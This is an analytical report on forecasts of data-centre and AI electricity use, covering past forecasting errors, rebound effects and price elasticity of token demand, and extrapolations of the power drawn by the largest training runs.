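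The model behind the plan starts from the number of times transistors switch. In processors since 1971, the number of instructions carried out has grown roughly as the number of switches to the power of two-thirds. Doubling the instructions therefore takes 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as many switches, which cancels much of the saving from reducing the energy per switch. SIA and SRC admitted that nobody clearly understood why the exponent was two-thirds. They calculated that raising it by about 30% would make computing a million times more efficient. The forecast is fragile because it depends so heavily on this unexplained exponent, especially as SIA and SRC also noted in their slides that GPUs and specialised chips need fewer switches for the same work.

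The date is also hard to reproduce. The slides give computing's energy use in 2018 as about 10¹⁸ joules (1 EJ). Doubling every three years would bring it to about 160 EJ in 2040. If world primary energy use grew 2% a year from 655 EJ in 2025, it would be about 880 EJ in 2040, and computing would not overtake it until about 2048. But computing would pass world electricity use before 2040. The plan's chart may use a higher starting point, but its rounded numbers fit electricity much better than total energy.

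A US government-backed programme on chip efficiency may also have confused electricity with total energy. According to SLAC's *EES2 Anniversary Media Kit* (2024), semiconductors could consume nearly 20% of "planetary energy production" by 2030. Doubling every three years from 1 EJ in 2018 gives 16 EJ in 2030, which is about 15% of the world's present electricity consumption but 2.4% of its primary energy.

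SIA and SRC treated the steep curve as avoidable, and also drew a "market dynamics limited" scenario in which the energy needed stops computing capacity from growing and consumption levels off. They used the steep curve to argue for research into new kinds of computing, as part of a request for $3.4 billion more a year in federal funding. So far, growth has been slower than the curve, which implies about 1,400 TWh in 2025. That is two to three times the estimates for data centres, although the plan also counted computers elsewhere.

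### The flat decade

Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) provided the strongest evidence against the high forecasts in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*. They built a bottom-up estimate by counting the servers, storage drives and network devices in different kinds of data centre and adding up the electricity each one used. They found that data centres used about 205 TWh in 2018, only 6% more than in 2010 (Masanet and Lei, 2020, *How much energy do data centers really use?*).

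Meanwhile the number of compute instances, roughly the number of applications running on the servers, rose by 550%. Electricity per instance therefore fell 20% a year, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Data Centers Successful in Energy Efficiency Measures*. Storage capacity grew 25-fold and internet traffic more than tenfold. Electricity per unit of traffic therefore fell at least 24% a year, compared with 15% in Andrae and Edler's best case, though they used a broader measure of traffic.

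Masanet and Lei give three reasons for the savings. Servers and drives became more efficient. Virtualisation, software that lets one server do the work of several, put idle machines to use. Companies moved their computing from small server rooms to large cloud centres with much better cooling. In a 2020 post on the study, Koomey reports that the number of servers per workload fell fivefold and that overhead, measured as power usage effectiveness, fell 25%.

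Chips can keep improving for some time, but the savings from consolidating servers and improving cooling are limited. If five servers are each busy 10% of the time, one server can do all their work and be busy half the time. Further consolidation can at most double that server's workload. The best sites have also already made most of the possible savings from cooling.

AI companies also have less to gain from moving to large, efficient sites because the major AI laboratories already use them, as David Mytton, who studies data centres' energy use, points out in *AI data center energy in 2026*. In 2022, Bashir and colleagues cited an estimate that traditional facilities still used nearly 20% of data centres' electricity. Even eliminating all of that use would offset less than a year and a half of growth at 17% a year.

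The finding that data centers' electricity use stayed flat for a decade is itself based on estimates. *How much energy do data centers use?* gives two figures for 2020, 196 TWh from Masanet's group and 400 TWh from Ralph Hintemann's, and treats both groups as credible. If the higher figure is closer to the truth, consumption may have grown considerably. Masanet and Lei also warned in 2020 that later in the 2020s, AI could make demand grow faster than efficiency improves.

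### The turn in the United States

The outlook for US data centres changed quickly between Berkeley Lab's reports. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimated that the centres had used 70 TWh in 2014 and would use about 73 TWh in 2020. The report used the bottom-up method and came after several years of slow growth in electricity use.

Growth in US data centres' electricity use was already returning. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* lowered the estimate for 2014 to 58 TWh but put consumption at 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. One major cause was the introduction of AI servers packed with GPUs. Data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and the laboratory expected them to use 6.7% to 12% by 2028.

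In the latest edition of *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) project that data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. Consumption would have to grow about 21% a year from 2023 to reach that level. The central figure of 11.8% is close to the 13% that Huber and Mills thought all digital equipment was using in the late 1990s.

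Other forecasters have also raised their numbers. James (2026) reports in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* that the research firm BNEF now expects US data centres to need 194 GW in 2035. BNEF's forecast was about 78 GW in April 2025 and 106 GW in December 2025. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from the US electricity research institute EPRI, gives a range for 2030 that is 60% higher than in EPRI's previous scenarios.

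These revisions are weaker evidence than the Berkeley Lab's figures for past years. EPRI works partly from announced projects, and Mytton warns that developers announce more than they build. During a boom, forecasters can also all raise their numbers because they are relying on the same few years of growth. But the rise to 176 TWh has already happened, and anyone who assumed in 2018 that alarming forecasts fail would have missed a more than twofold increase over the next five years.

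### What the errors have in common

Expressed as yearly growth, the forecasts that were too high and the one that was too low look rather alike.

| Forecast | Growth forecast per year | Growth that followed per year |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, US data centres, from 2006 | 15% | 4% (2005–2010), 1% (2010–2014) |
| Andrae and Edler, world data centres, 2010–2030, best case | 9% | 6–10% (2010–2025) |
| Same, expected case | 15% | 6–10% (2010–2025) |
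| Same, worst case | 20% | 6–10% (2010–2025) |
| SIA and SRC, all computing, from 2018 | 26% | 13–21% (2018–2025, data centres only) |
| Shehabi and colleagues, US data centres, 2014–2020 | 1% | 7% (2014–2018), 18% (2018–2023) |

The ranges for world data centres come from comparing Masanet's figures for 2010 and 2018 with the two estimates for 2025, from the IEA and the Energy Institute. The upper ends are probably too high, because the Energy Institute may count more facilities. Huber and Mills are omitted because their starting level was already wrong.

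Most of these forecasters extrapolated from a short run of data. Cisco had forecast that traffic within and between data centres would grow 23% a year up to 2018, and Andrae and Edler assumed that rate would continue to 2030. The EPA projected a boom in electricity use, but growth slowed. Electricity use rose rapidly during a period when Berkeley Lab's researchers had projected little growth.

These forecasts also assumed that efficiency would improve at a fixed rate, although operators work harder to save electricity when it costs more. Özgün and colleagues make this point about Bitcoin, which some people expected to consume all of the world's electricity. Its share stayed below 0.5%, partly because high costs led miners to use more efficient machines. A fixed rate can also be too optimistic. A forecaster who assumed in 2018 that electricity per compute instance would keep falling 20% a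 year would have relied on savings from consolidation that were running out.

Bottom-up forecasts can also be wrong. Huber and Mills counted devices but used inaccurate figures. Berkeley Lab's researchers counted them carefully in 2016 but could not include AI servers that nobody had yet bought. A good inventory gives forecasters a reliable starting point, but they still have to guess how much equipment companies will buy beyond what they have already ordered.

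Poor disclosure makes even the current electricity use that forecasts start from uncertain. Arman Shehabi of Berkeley Lab told DCD, a data-centre trade publication, that data were especially hard to get from Chinese companies and from firms that run their own data centres. Estimates of current US use still differ. Marshall (2026), in *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, puts data centres' share of US electricity at roughly 4.5%, which would be around 190 TWh. The think tank cited by E&E News estimates 256 TWh, and McCarthy (2026) reports an Energy Institute figure of nearly 313 TWh for 2025. At 20% growth a year, use would take almost three years to rise from the lowest of these estimates to the highest.

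Forecasts differ more the further ahead they look. Wu and Brocklehurst (2025), in *Total Energy Model 4.0*, found that published estimates for 2030 differed more than tenfold. Their own model avoids extrapolating sales or traffic, but they call its results for AI unrealistic without added limits on chips, power and money.

### Which forecasts people remember

People remember these cases largely because the numbers were startling, so they are not a random sample of past forecasts and the record is not a fair reference class. American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo* traced every source it found for the claim that computers used 8% of US electricity back to Huber and Mills. Koomey complained in 2000 that journalists kept repeating their figures after he and his colleagues had refuted them.

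Andrae and Edler's work received similar treatment. Andrae later lowered the forecasts, but people still cite the old figures out of context, according to DCD's *Episode 3 Anders Andrae Huawei Technologies*. Those who cite the 51% figure as a failed prediction are usually citing a case that Andrae and Edler thought unlikely. Their best case is much less well known, though it may turn out about right.

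Some sponsors also had reason to prefer large numbers. The Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal-industry association, published the report behind the Forbes article, and SIA and SRC were asking for research money. This does not make their forecasts wrong, but it makes them a poor guide to the errors of forecasters without a financial interest in the result.

Forecasts that were too low attract less attention. Andrae and Edler cited an IEA estimate that world electricity demand would rise from about 20,000 TWh in 2010 to about 28,000 TWh in 2030, but the world consumed 28,600 TWh in 2025. They also mentioned GreenTouch, an industry consortium that expected communication networks to cut their electricity use by 90% between 2010 and 2020.

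A better test would compare every forecast published before a certain date with what happened. Mytton and a co-author reviewed a much broader sample, 258 estimates from 46 publications, and found only two reliable sources. But they assessed the quality of the evidence behind the estimates, and a well-sourced forecast can still be wrong.

The well-known failed forecasts are also few, and they overlap in time. The same shift to virtual servers and cloud centres undermined both the EPA's forecast and Andrae and Edler's, so the two amount to little more than one independent test. They give good reason to doubt forecasts that extend a few years of growth for two decades, but they are weak evidence that future energy use will be low.

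## How cheaper AI raises demand, and why that limits reference-class forecasts

Most of the forecasts that failed treated growth in computing and growth in efficiency as separate trends. The two are linked, because more efficient AI is usually cheaper and people then use more of it. Economists call this rebound if the extra use cancels part of the electricity saved, and backfire, or the Jevons paradox, if the extra use exceeds the saving. Bashir and colleagues point out that the outcome depends largely on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%.

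### When efficiency raises energy use

Suppose an innovation cuts the energy per task by *a* per cent and the price per task by *b* per cent, both small. With a price elasticity of *ε*, people buy about *ε* × *b* per cent more tasks, and

*percentage change in total energy ≈ ε × b − a*

Better software usually cuts price and energy by the same proportion. A program that needs half as many operations takes half the chip time and half the electricity, so *a* equals *b*, and total energy use rises if the elasticity is above 1. If a large improvement cuts both price and energy per task by a factor of *g*, the number of tasks is multiplied by *g*^*ε* and total energy by *g*^(*ε* − 1). With an elasticity of 1.5, a tenfold improvement leads to about 32 times as many tasks, each using a tenth of the energy, so total energy use roughly triples.

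A chip that merely draws less power lowers the price much less, because its owner still pays for the chip, the building and the staff. If electricity is a share *s* of the cost of a task, an *a* per cent cut in energy lowers the price by only *s* × *a* per cent, and total energy use rises only if *s* × *ε* is above 1. At a share of 12%, the elasticity would have to exceed 1 ÷ 0.12, or 8.3. Large savings need an even higher elasticity, because even free electricity would lower the price by only 12%. A tenfold cut in energy lowers the price by 10.8%, and the elasticity would have to be about 20 to offset the saving.

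| Price elasticity | Total energy if price and energy per task both fall tenfold | Total energy if only the electricity bill falls tenfold (12% of cost) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32× | 0.11× |
| 1 | 1× | 0.11× |
| 1.5 | 3.2× | 0.12× |
| 3 | 100× | 0.14× |

People often confuse these cases because they call both kinds of progress "efficiency". Someone who cites Jevons to argue that low-power chips will raise consumption applies the condition for software to hardware. Someone who dismisses rebound because electricity is a small part of AI's cost makes the opposite mistake, since much of the fall in energy per task has come from software, which also saves chip time. Real chips also combine the two kinds of progress. A new chip that does twice as many operations a second for the same power and price halves both the energy and the cost of each operation, so it has the same effect as better software.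 If the maker charges twice as much for it, most of the cost reduction disappears.

Prices can also fall further than energy use. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by 80%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cut to better models and software. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also describes fierce competition with Anthropic and pressure from cheaper Chinese models. Any part of the cut that came out of OpenAI's profit margin saved no energy, and without energy savings even a small rise in demand increases total consumption.

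A data centre that has reached the limit of its grid connection can't buy more electricity at any price. If its operator installs chips that use half the energy per operation, the data centre can run twice as many operations, and its electricity use stays at the limit. Rebound is then 100%, although electricity may be only 12% of costs. Where developers are queuing for grid connections, this probably describes rebound better than the formula with the 12% share.

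### Coal, lighting and whole economies

The English economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that coal consumption had soared after James Watt's steam engine reduced the coal needed for a given job. Fuel was probably a much larger share of the cost of running a steam engine than electricity is of running AI, so saving fuel alone could make steam power considerably cheaper. But backfire, meaning that consumption is higher than it would have been without the efficiency gain, is much harder to establish than a rise over time. Britain's population and industry were also growing, so people might have burned more coal even with the old engines.

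Lighting has a longer and better-measured record. *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2015) found that the real price of light in Britain fell 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, while consumption rose 40,000-fold. Real spending on light therefore rose about 13-fold. If price had caused all the growth in consumption, the elasticity would be about 1.3 (ln 40,000 ÷ ln 3,000), but higher incomes and a larger population also contributed.

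Fouquet and Pearson estimated the effects of price and income on demand for light separately. The price elasticity climbed to 1.7 between the 1840s and the 1890s, and the income elasticity, the percentage rise in demand for a 1% rise in income, climbed to 3.5. At a price elasticity of 1.7, people use about 50 times as much light when its price falls by 90%. Both elasticities fell rapidly in the twentieth century, though rebound still seemed potentially important at the end of the century.

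Fouquet (2016), in *Lessons from energy history for climate policy*, describes a similar pattern for energy services in general. In Britain, demand responded to income fairly strongly when the country was poor, most strongly at middle incomes, and less strongly at high ones. This pattern follows a country's income, and most spending on AI comes from rich countries and large companies, so AI's newness alone is not a reason to expect the strongest response. Demand for a new service may still go through its own period of strong response to income in a rich country, but the British data don't show whether it does.

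Extrapolating from old elasticities has already led to one questionable forecast. *Solid-State Lighting* (2010), by Jeff Tsao and co-authors, projected the effects of LEDs and similar lamps from people's past behaviour. A Knowledge Problem blog post about *The Economist*'s coverage of the work gives the result as up to ten times as much light within 20 years, which could outweigh the lamps' better efficiency. In the United States, at least, where most rooms were already bright enough, electricity use for lighting has since fallen.

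Rebound can also spread beyond the service that became cheaper. *Position* (Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct rebound, which is more use of the same service, from indirect rebound, which is new uses that lower costs make possible, and from economy-wide rebound through higher productivity. It focuses on open AI models, which other people can cheaply adapt into their own versions after a company releases them. One family of models had 146 documented offshoots. Each takes little energy, but the paper estimates that together the offshoots could use between half and three times as much computation as the original training.

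A 2021 review led by Paul Brockway of the University of Leeds concluded that economy-wide rebound may cancel more than half of the savings expected from energy efficiency in general. Most efficiency measures would still save some energy at that level of rebound. Raza and colleagues say that nobody can yet firmly establish the causal effect for AI.

### How buyers respond to the price of tokens

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the first estimates of how demand for AI responds to price. It uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access hundreds of models. Several companies often run the same open-source model at different prices, so Demirer and colleagues could compare the companies' daily token sales for the same model. They controlled for speed and the length of text each company's service could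 handle.

Demirer and colleagues estimated elasticities of 1.08 and 1.11, depending on the controls, so a company that charged 1% less sold about 1.1% more tokens. The elasticity for the whole market must be smaller than these estimates, which would otherwise suggest slight backfire. Many of the extra tokens came from customers who switched between companies selling the same model, and a price cut by every company at once would cause no such switching. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper companies automatically, so the estimates partly measure how that software responds to prices. They concluded that backfire was unlikely in the short run but possible over years, because firms take time to decide how to use AI.

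A New York University student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), reached a similar range with a different method. It grouped each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value products and estimated an average elasticity of 0.78, assuming that the whole market was twice the observed use. When Lisk assumed 1.5 times instead, the elasticity rose to 1.10. Whether the estimate is above 1 therefore depends on the size of the whole market, which nobody knows.

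Over the 27 weeks the thesis covers, tokens used on OpenRouter tripled, although the posted prices of individual models hardly changed. Better models and new customers must account for much of the increase. The estimates by Lisk and by Demirer and colleagues exclude this general growth by design, because they compare products on the same day or in the same week.

Large discounts in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. From late July to mid-August, developers on OpenRouter paid 90% less than the original price for Luna and 60% less for Terra, the mid-range GPT-5.6 model (the discounts were 50% for the first three days). OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra. These increases imply elasticities of 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra.

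Most of that response was users switching from other models. About three-quarters of the market share the two models gained came from other developers. Their combined share of all tokens rose about 11-fold, from 0.7% to 7.8%. Since their combined use can't have grown more than 13.8-fold, total use of the platform grew by about a quarter at most. Both models were also less than three weeks old when the discounts began, so their use was probably rising anyway. After OpenRouter's part of the discount ended and prices doubled, average daily use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the sale, so price wasn't the only influence.

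Figures for a whole year suggest a much stronger response. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an analysis by the consultancy Bain, which found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while use grew 450%. If price had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 2.5. But Bain's analysts also point to companies upgrading to newer models and to agents that use more tokens per request, so demand grew partly because the product improved.

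More recent spending data suggest demand has limits. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports figures from Ramp, a corporate spending platform. The average price US businesses paid per million tokens fell 41% between March and September 2026, from $1.15 to 68 cents. In August, the top 1% of spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10%. OpenAI's effective price had fallen 38% since the start of August, and Anthropic's had fallen 22%. If prices fell by similar amounts for the biggest spenders, their token use rose by 15% to 45%, which implies an elasticity of roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

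One month is a short period, and companies were also steering employees towards smaller models, which lowers the average price they pay even if no model gets cheaper. Still, this is the only one of these episodes in which the heaviest users spent less.

| Evidence | Implied price elasticity | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Light in Britain, 1800–2000, Fouquet and Pearson | 1.3 | Incomes and population also grew |
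| Light in Britain, nineteenth-century peak, Fouquet and Pearson | 1.7 | Later elasticities were much lower |
| Open-source models, Demirer and colleagues | 1.1 | Includes switching between sellers |
| Groups of models, Lisk | 0.8–1.1 | Depends on the assumed size of the market |
| Luna and Terra discounts, OpenRouter | 1.1 and 1.9 | Mostly switching from other models |
| Tokens in 2025, Bain analysis in Rogelberg | 2.5 | Models improved and agents spread |
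| Largest spenders in August 2026, Roytburg | 0.6–0.8 | One month, and a shift to smaller models |

For the market as a whole, the short-run elasticity seems most likely to be a little below 1. The long-run elasticity could well be above 1, but the yearly figures can't separate the effect of price from that of better models. A pure saving in electricity would backfire only if the elasticity reached 8.3, and no estimate comes near that.

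Some AI use is free to the user. Wing's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?*, an investor's analysis, cites Google's disclosures that its models processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, 480 trillion a year later and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. These totals include free services such as the AI summaries above search results. Cheaper tokens increase free use when Google decides it can afford to offer more, so an elasticity estimated from developers' purchases may not apply. Growth also slowed, from about 49-fold in the first year to about sevenfold in the second.

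### Did AI backfire in 2025?

Electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, while energy per task fell at least tenfold by the IEA's estimate. Taken literally, these figures mean that the number of tasks grew about 15-fold:

*1.5 times the electricity ÷ 0.1 times the energy per task = 15 times the tasks*

If prices also fell tenfold, the elasticity would be about 1.2 (ln 15 ÷ ln 10), just enough for backfire. However, the IEA reports that major model providers had three times as many active users as a year earlier and five times the revenue. Revenue per task would then have fallen by only two-thirds, and using that as the price gives an elasticity of about 2.5. Figures from the same year can therefore give very different elasticities.

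The calculation also assumes that people kept doing the same kinds of task. The tenfold saving applies to like-for-like tasks, but newer uses such as agents need far more energy per task. Suppose that 100 simple queries used 100 units of energy in the first year. A year later, a simple query takes 0.1 units, and total energy use has risen to 150 units. If people send 300 simple queries, those use 30 units. The other 120 units are enough for only four heavier tasks that each use 300 times as much energy as a simple query. The number of tasks has then roughly tripled instead of growing 15-fold, though the computers have done as much work as 1,500 simple queries would need.

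A year earlier, models may have been unable to do those four heavy tasks at any price, so the tasks are not really a response to a lower price for the old ones. Training also used some of the electricity, and a company can train a bigger model even if no one sends more queries.

Demirer and colleagues found that the price of GPT-4-level performance, the best available in 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. Yet the average price paid on OpenRouter stayed fairly steady through 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens, because developers kept moving to better models. If energy use follows price even roughly, the average energy per token may have fallen much less than the energy for a fixed task.

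### Other feedbacks

Higher incomes from AI can also raise demand for AI and for energy in general. The IEA expects the effect on energy to be weaker than the effect on output, because the gains are largest in office-based services and in rich countries, where extra income adds relatively little energy use. The effect on energy would be stronger if AI greatly expanded manufacturing and construction.

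New AI abilities create new uses. Michele Catasta, the president of the software company Replit, says in OpenAI's announcement that Luna made products possible that Replit had not expected to build for a long time. Competition among developers may also add to the demand for computing, even when buyers are satisfied. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, by Zhang and Zhang, presents an economic model in which customers care about how an AI model compares with its rivals, so one company's improvement reduces the value of the others' models. Every company then has to keep improving, which takes more training. This result is theoretical and doesn't include an estimate of the extra energy.

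AI already improves the software that runs it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, worked on its own within a human-supervised process to rewrite some of its kernels, the low-level programs that do its arithmetic on the chips. The new kernels helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%, and Sol's experiments made token generation over 15% more efficient. These gains are modest compared with a tenfold fall in energy per task each year. How much they matter for a forecast depends on whether each better model finds the next improvement faster.

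AI could also increase energy supply. Software can already help grid operators carry more power over existing lines, and money from the AI boom is helping to finance new equipment. In a more extreme scenario, robots would build power stations.

For now, limited supply mostly holds demand back. The IEA describes shortages of electricity, grid connections, chips and capital, and it expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last at least until the end of 2027. Communities are also opposing new data centres. These limits keep prices higher than they would otherwise be and leave some demand unmet. They may also lead companies to work harder on efficiency, which would allow more use later.

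Total AI use depends heavily on how strong these feedbacks are. Suppose each extra unit of use leads, through higher incomes and better technology, to a further *f* units. Those lead to *f*² more, and so on, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) units. If *f* is 0.2, the feedbacks add a quarter to the original increase. At 0.5 they double it, and at 0.9 they multiply it by ten. If *f* reaches 1, use keeps growing until something else limits it. An error of 0.1 in *f* therefore has little effect when *f* is small, but can double the total when *f* is near 1.

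### The argument over reference classes

A reference-class forecast assumes that the causes of growth in past cases will work in much the same way again. Demand for earlier technologies depended on people, who wanted only a certain amount of light and could watch only so many hours of video. Wiesner and colleagues argue that most computing eventually reached such limits, which gave efficiency gains time to catch up with demand. Models that reason at length have no obvious limit like this, because more computation keeps improving their answers.

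Wiesner and colleagues go too far in calling this demand "virtually unbounded", because somebody has to pay for each answer and a slightly better one may not be worth the money. The companies in Ramp's data were already choosing cheaper models in 2026. The most advanced models' share of usage fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September.

The argument is stronger for transformative AI because such systems would do much of the work that determines demand for AI and energy. They could earn the income that pays for more computing, design the chips and place orders with other AI systems. In the age of steam, people designed the new engines and decided whether to open factories. An elasticity estimated from a period when only people did these things might be far too low.

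Defenders of reference classes can reply that older technologies also fed back on growth. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and steam trains carried the coal to market. Electric motors drove the factories that made generators. The growth records of those periods include these effects, so a forecast based on industrialisation allows for feedback. But people still had to run the mines and design the machines, and the feedback stayed weak because the supply of people grew slowly. AI that could replace most of these workers would remove that limit.

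New technologies usually spread slowly. American factories didn't get most of their mechanical power from electric motors until about four decades after the first public power stations opened in the 1880s, partly because the factories had to be redesigned around the motors. AI software has spread much faster, with the number of users tripling in a single year. But a power station or a chip factory still takes years to build, so past construction is a better guide to energy supply than to demand for AI.

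A third defence is that a poor reference class may still predict better than an untested model. A model that includes all the feedbacks needs elasticities that nobody has measured under transformative AI, and small errors in them can change the result enormously, as the calculation above illustrates. The failed computing forecasts also rested on mechanisms that sounded reasonable. These are good reasons to use past growth for forecasts of the next few years.

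The slow growth of data centres' electricity use in the 2010s may be evidence that AI is unlikely to transform the economy. But it is of little use for estimating how much energy the world would use if AI did, because that estimate already assumes the transformation.

Forecasters also disagree about which past cases belong in the reference class, and the choice greatly affects the forecast. The table shows what annual electricity use by AI-focused data centres, roughly 155 TWh in 2025, would reach after ten years at several past growth rates.

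| Reference class | Growth per year | AI-focused data centres after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| World data centres, 2010–2018 | 0.7% | 170 TWh |
| World energy use over 75 years of growth | 2.4% | 200 TWh |
| Use of light in Britain, 1800–2000 | 5.4% | 260 TWh |
| World data centres, 2025 | 17% | 750 TWh |
| AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 50% | 8,900 TWh |

The highest result is more than 50 times the lowest and equals nearly a third of the electricity the world consumed in 2025. The lighting row is near the bottom even though it measures growth in light, without subtracting the energy saved by better lamps. The slow classes describe large, established uses of energy or long averages. AI-focused data centres use only about half a per cent of the world's electricity, so they can grow quickly for years before they strain total supply. The fastest class covers a single year in which companies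 were racing to build.

For the next two or three years, recent growth in AI-focused centres is probably the most relevant record, adjusted down for shortages of power and memory. Over ten years, even the 17% rate would be a bold assumption in an ordinary economy, but it could be far too low if AI systems were building their own data centres and power stations, which no technology in the past cases could do.

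## Extrapolating the power needed to train the largest models

Pure trend extrapolation leaves out these feedbacks. The clearest example for AI is Epoch AI's 2025 projection that the largest training runs would probably draw 4 to 16 GW each by 2030. The largest runs of 2025 drew 100 to 150 MW.

The full calculation is in EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a joint study by the two organisations. Its figures are for peak power during one training run, including the power used by cooling and other equipment in the building.

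### Dividing computation by efficiency and time

Power is energy divided by time, so the usual division of computation by efficiency needs one more term, the length of the run:

*growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)*

If computation grows 4-fold a year, efficiency 1.4-fold and run length 1.26-fold, power grows 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26), or about 2.27-fold. Epoch AI directly estimated the power of the largest runs from 2018 to 2025 and found similar growth of 2.2-fold a year.

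Computation is the fastest-growing of the three. The amount used to train models that were among the ten largest at release has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.9. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took about 20 times as much computation as GPT-4 had two years earlier. Epoch AI later estimated that the computation used to train language models has grown roughly 5-fold a year since 2020, with an interval of 4 to 6.

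EPRI averaged the yearly efficiency gains from two samples of chips, 26% and 40%, to get 33%. A higher case of 52% a year assumes an extra doubling over five years as developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

Growth in the length of training runs is the rate that the study expects to slow. Runs have lengthened by 26% a year across notable models since 2010 and by about 50% a year among the largest models since 2018. Spreading the same computation over a longer run requires fewer chips at once, which lowers peak power but doesn't save energy. Many runs already take about 100 days. At 26% growth a year, they would take 400 days within six years, which is close to the useful maximum of 14 or 15 months. If a run took longer than that, a rival could start later with better chips and methods and finish on the same day with a better model. Competition gives developers reason to keep runs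 well below this maximum, so the study assumes that run length will grow by 10% to 20% a year.

The last step was a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks the three rates at random from their ranges and works out the growth in power each time. The middle result was 2.6-fold a year, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2 and 2.9. The starting point was 80 megawatts at the beginning of 2025. That is the value on the fitted trend line, and Grok 3 actually drew about 150 megawatts. Five years of growth then give the published range:

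- 0.08 GW × 2.2⁵ = 4.1 GW
- 0.08 GW × 2.9⁵ = 16.4 GW

A rougher extrapolation starts from 0.1 GW and applies 2.2-fold annual growth for six years, to the end of 2030, which gives about 11 GW. Stopping a year earlier gives 5 GW, so the estimate depends on whether "by 2030" means the beginning or the end of the year.

### Changing one rate at a time

The table starts from 80 megawatts and uses middle values for the three rates, then changes one of them in each row.

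| Assumption | Growth in power per year | Largest run at the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle values: computation 4.2×, efficiency 1.42×, run length 1.15× | 2.57× | 9 GW |
| Computation 3.6× | 2.20× | 4 GW |
| Computation 4.9× | 3.00× | 19 GW |
| Efficiency 1.26× | 2.90× | 16 GW |
| Efficiency 1.52× | 2.40× | 6 GW |
| Run length 1.10× | 2.69× | 11 GW |
| Run length 1.26× | 2.35× | 6 GW |
| Run length 1.50× | 1.97× | 2 GW |

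Uncertainty about computation alone produces a range as wide as the published one. The recent growth in run length can't continue, because if it did, a training run would take more than two years by 2030 (last row).

The energy used by the largest training run grows about threefold a year, faster than its power, because runs are also getting longer. Even so, a 9 GW run at full power for 200 days would use only 43 TWh, or 0.15% of the electricity the world consumed in 2025.

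### Whether the rates are independent

Splitting power into three parts helps only if the parts are easier to predict than power itself. EPRI argues that the split helps because computation has grown steadily through many changes in the industry. Developers also need time to prepare data and run experiments before each larger model, which may keep growth in computation near fourfold even when chips suddenly improve.

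The weak point is the length of training runs. If runs stop getting longer, developers can keep computation on trend only by increasing cluster size even faster than before. They might instead accept slower growth in computation, as EPRI acknowledges, and this possibility is a good reason to prefer the historical growth rate of 2.2-fold a year to the simulation's 2.6-fold. The power capacity of leading AI supercomputers has grown more slowly still, at 1.95-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* extends that trend from a larger starting point and projects that the leading system in 2030 will need 9 GW, with two million chips and a hardware cost of $200 billion.

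Efficiency gains pose a similar problem because of the rebound effect: developers may use better chips to train larger models instead of using less power. Better training methods have not slowed the growth in computation so far. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted attention for matching American models with about a tenth of the training computation, and every large US cloud company then announced a substantial increase in AI investment for the year.

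### What companies have built since

Nobody can yet check the forecast against actual training runs, because developers rarely publish enough detail to estimate a run's power. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* charts the largest run in Epoch AI's database of models, and in August 2026 the record was still just over 100 megawatts. The trend would have put it at 300 to 400 megawatts by then, but the flat record may reflect secrecy more than a slowdown.

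Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements, and has recorded which site was the largest at each date. Its power figures cover only computing equipment, and cooling and other losses add 20% to 40%.

| Date | Largest AI site | Power of computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 237 MW |
| February 2025 | xAI, Colossus 1 | 278 MW |
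| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | xAI, Colossus 2 | 946 MW |
| October 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |
| February 2027 (projected) | xAI, Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW |
| May 2028 (projected) | Microsoft, Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW |

Epoch AI's fitted trend has a doubling time of ten months, or 2.3-fold growth a year. Comparing only the first record with the one from October 2026 gives a doubling time of about a year. Both rates are close to the 2.2-fold annual growth for training runs. Individual entries are less certain than the trend, since Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives about an 80% chance that an estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

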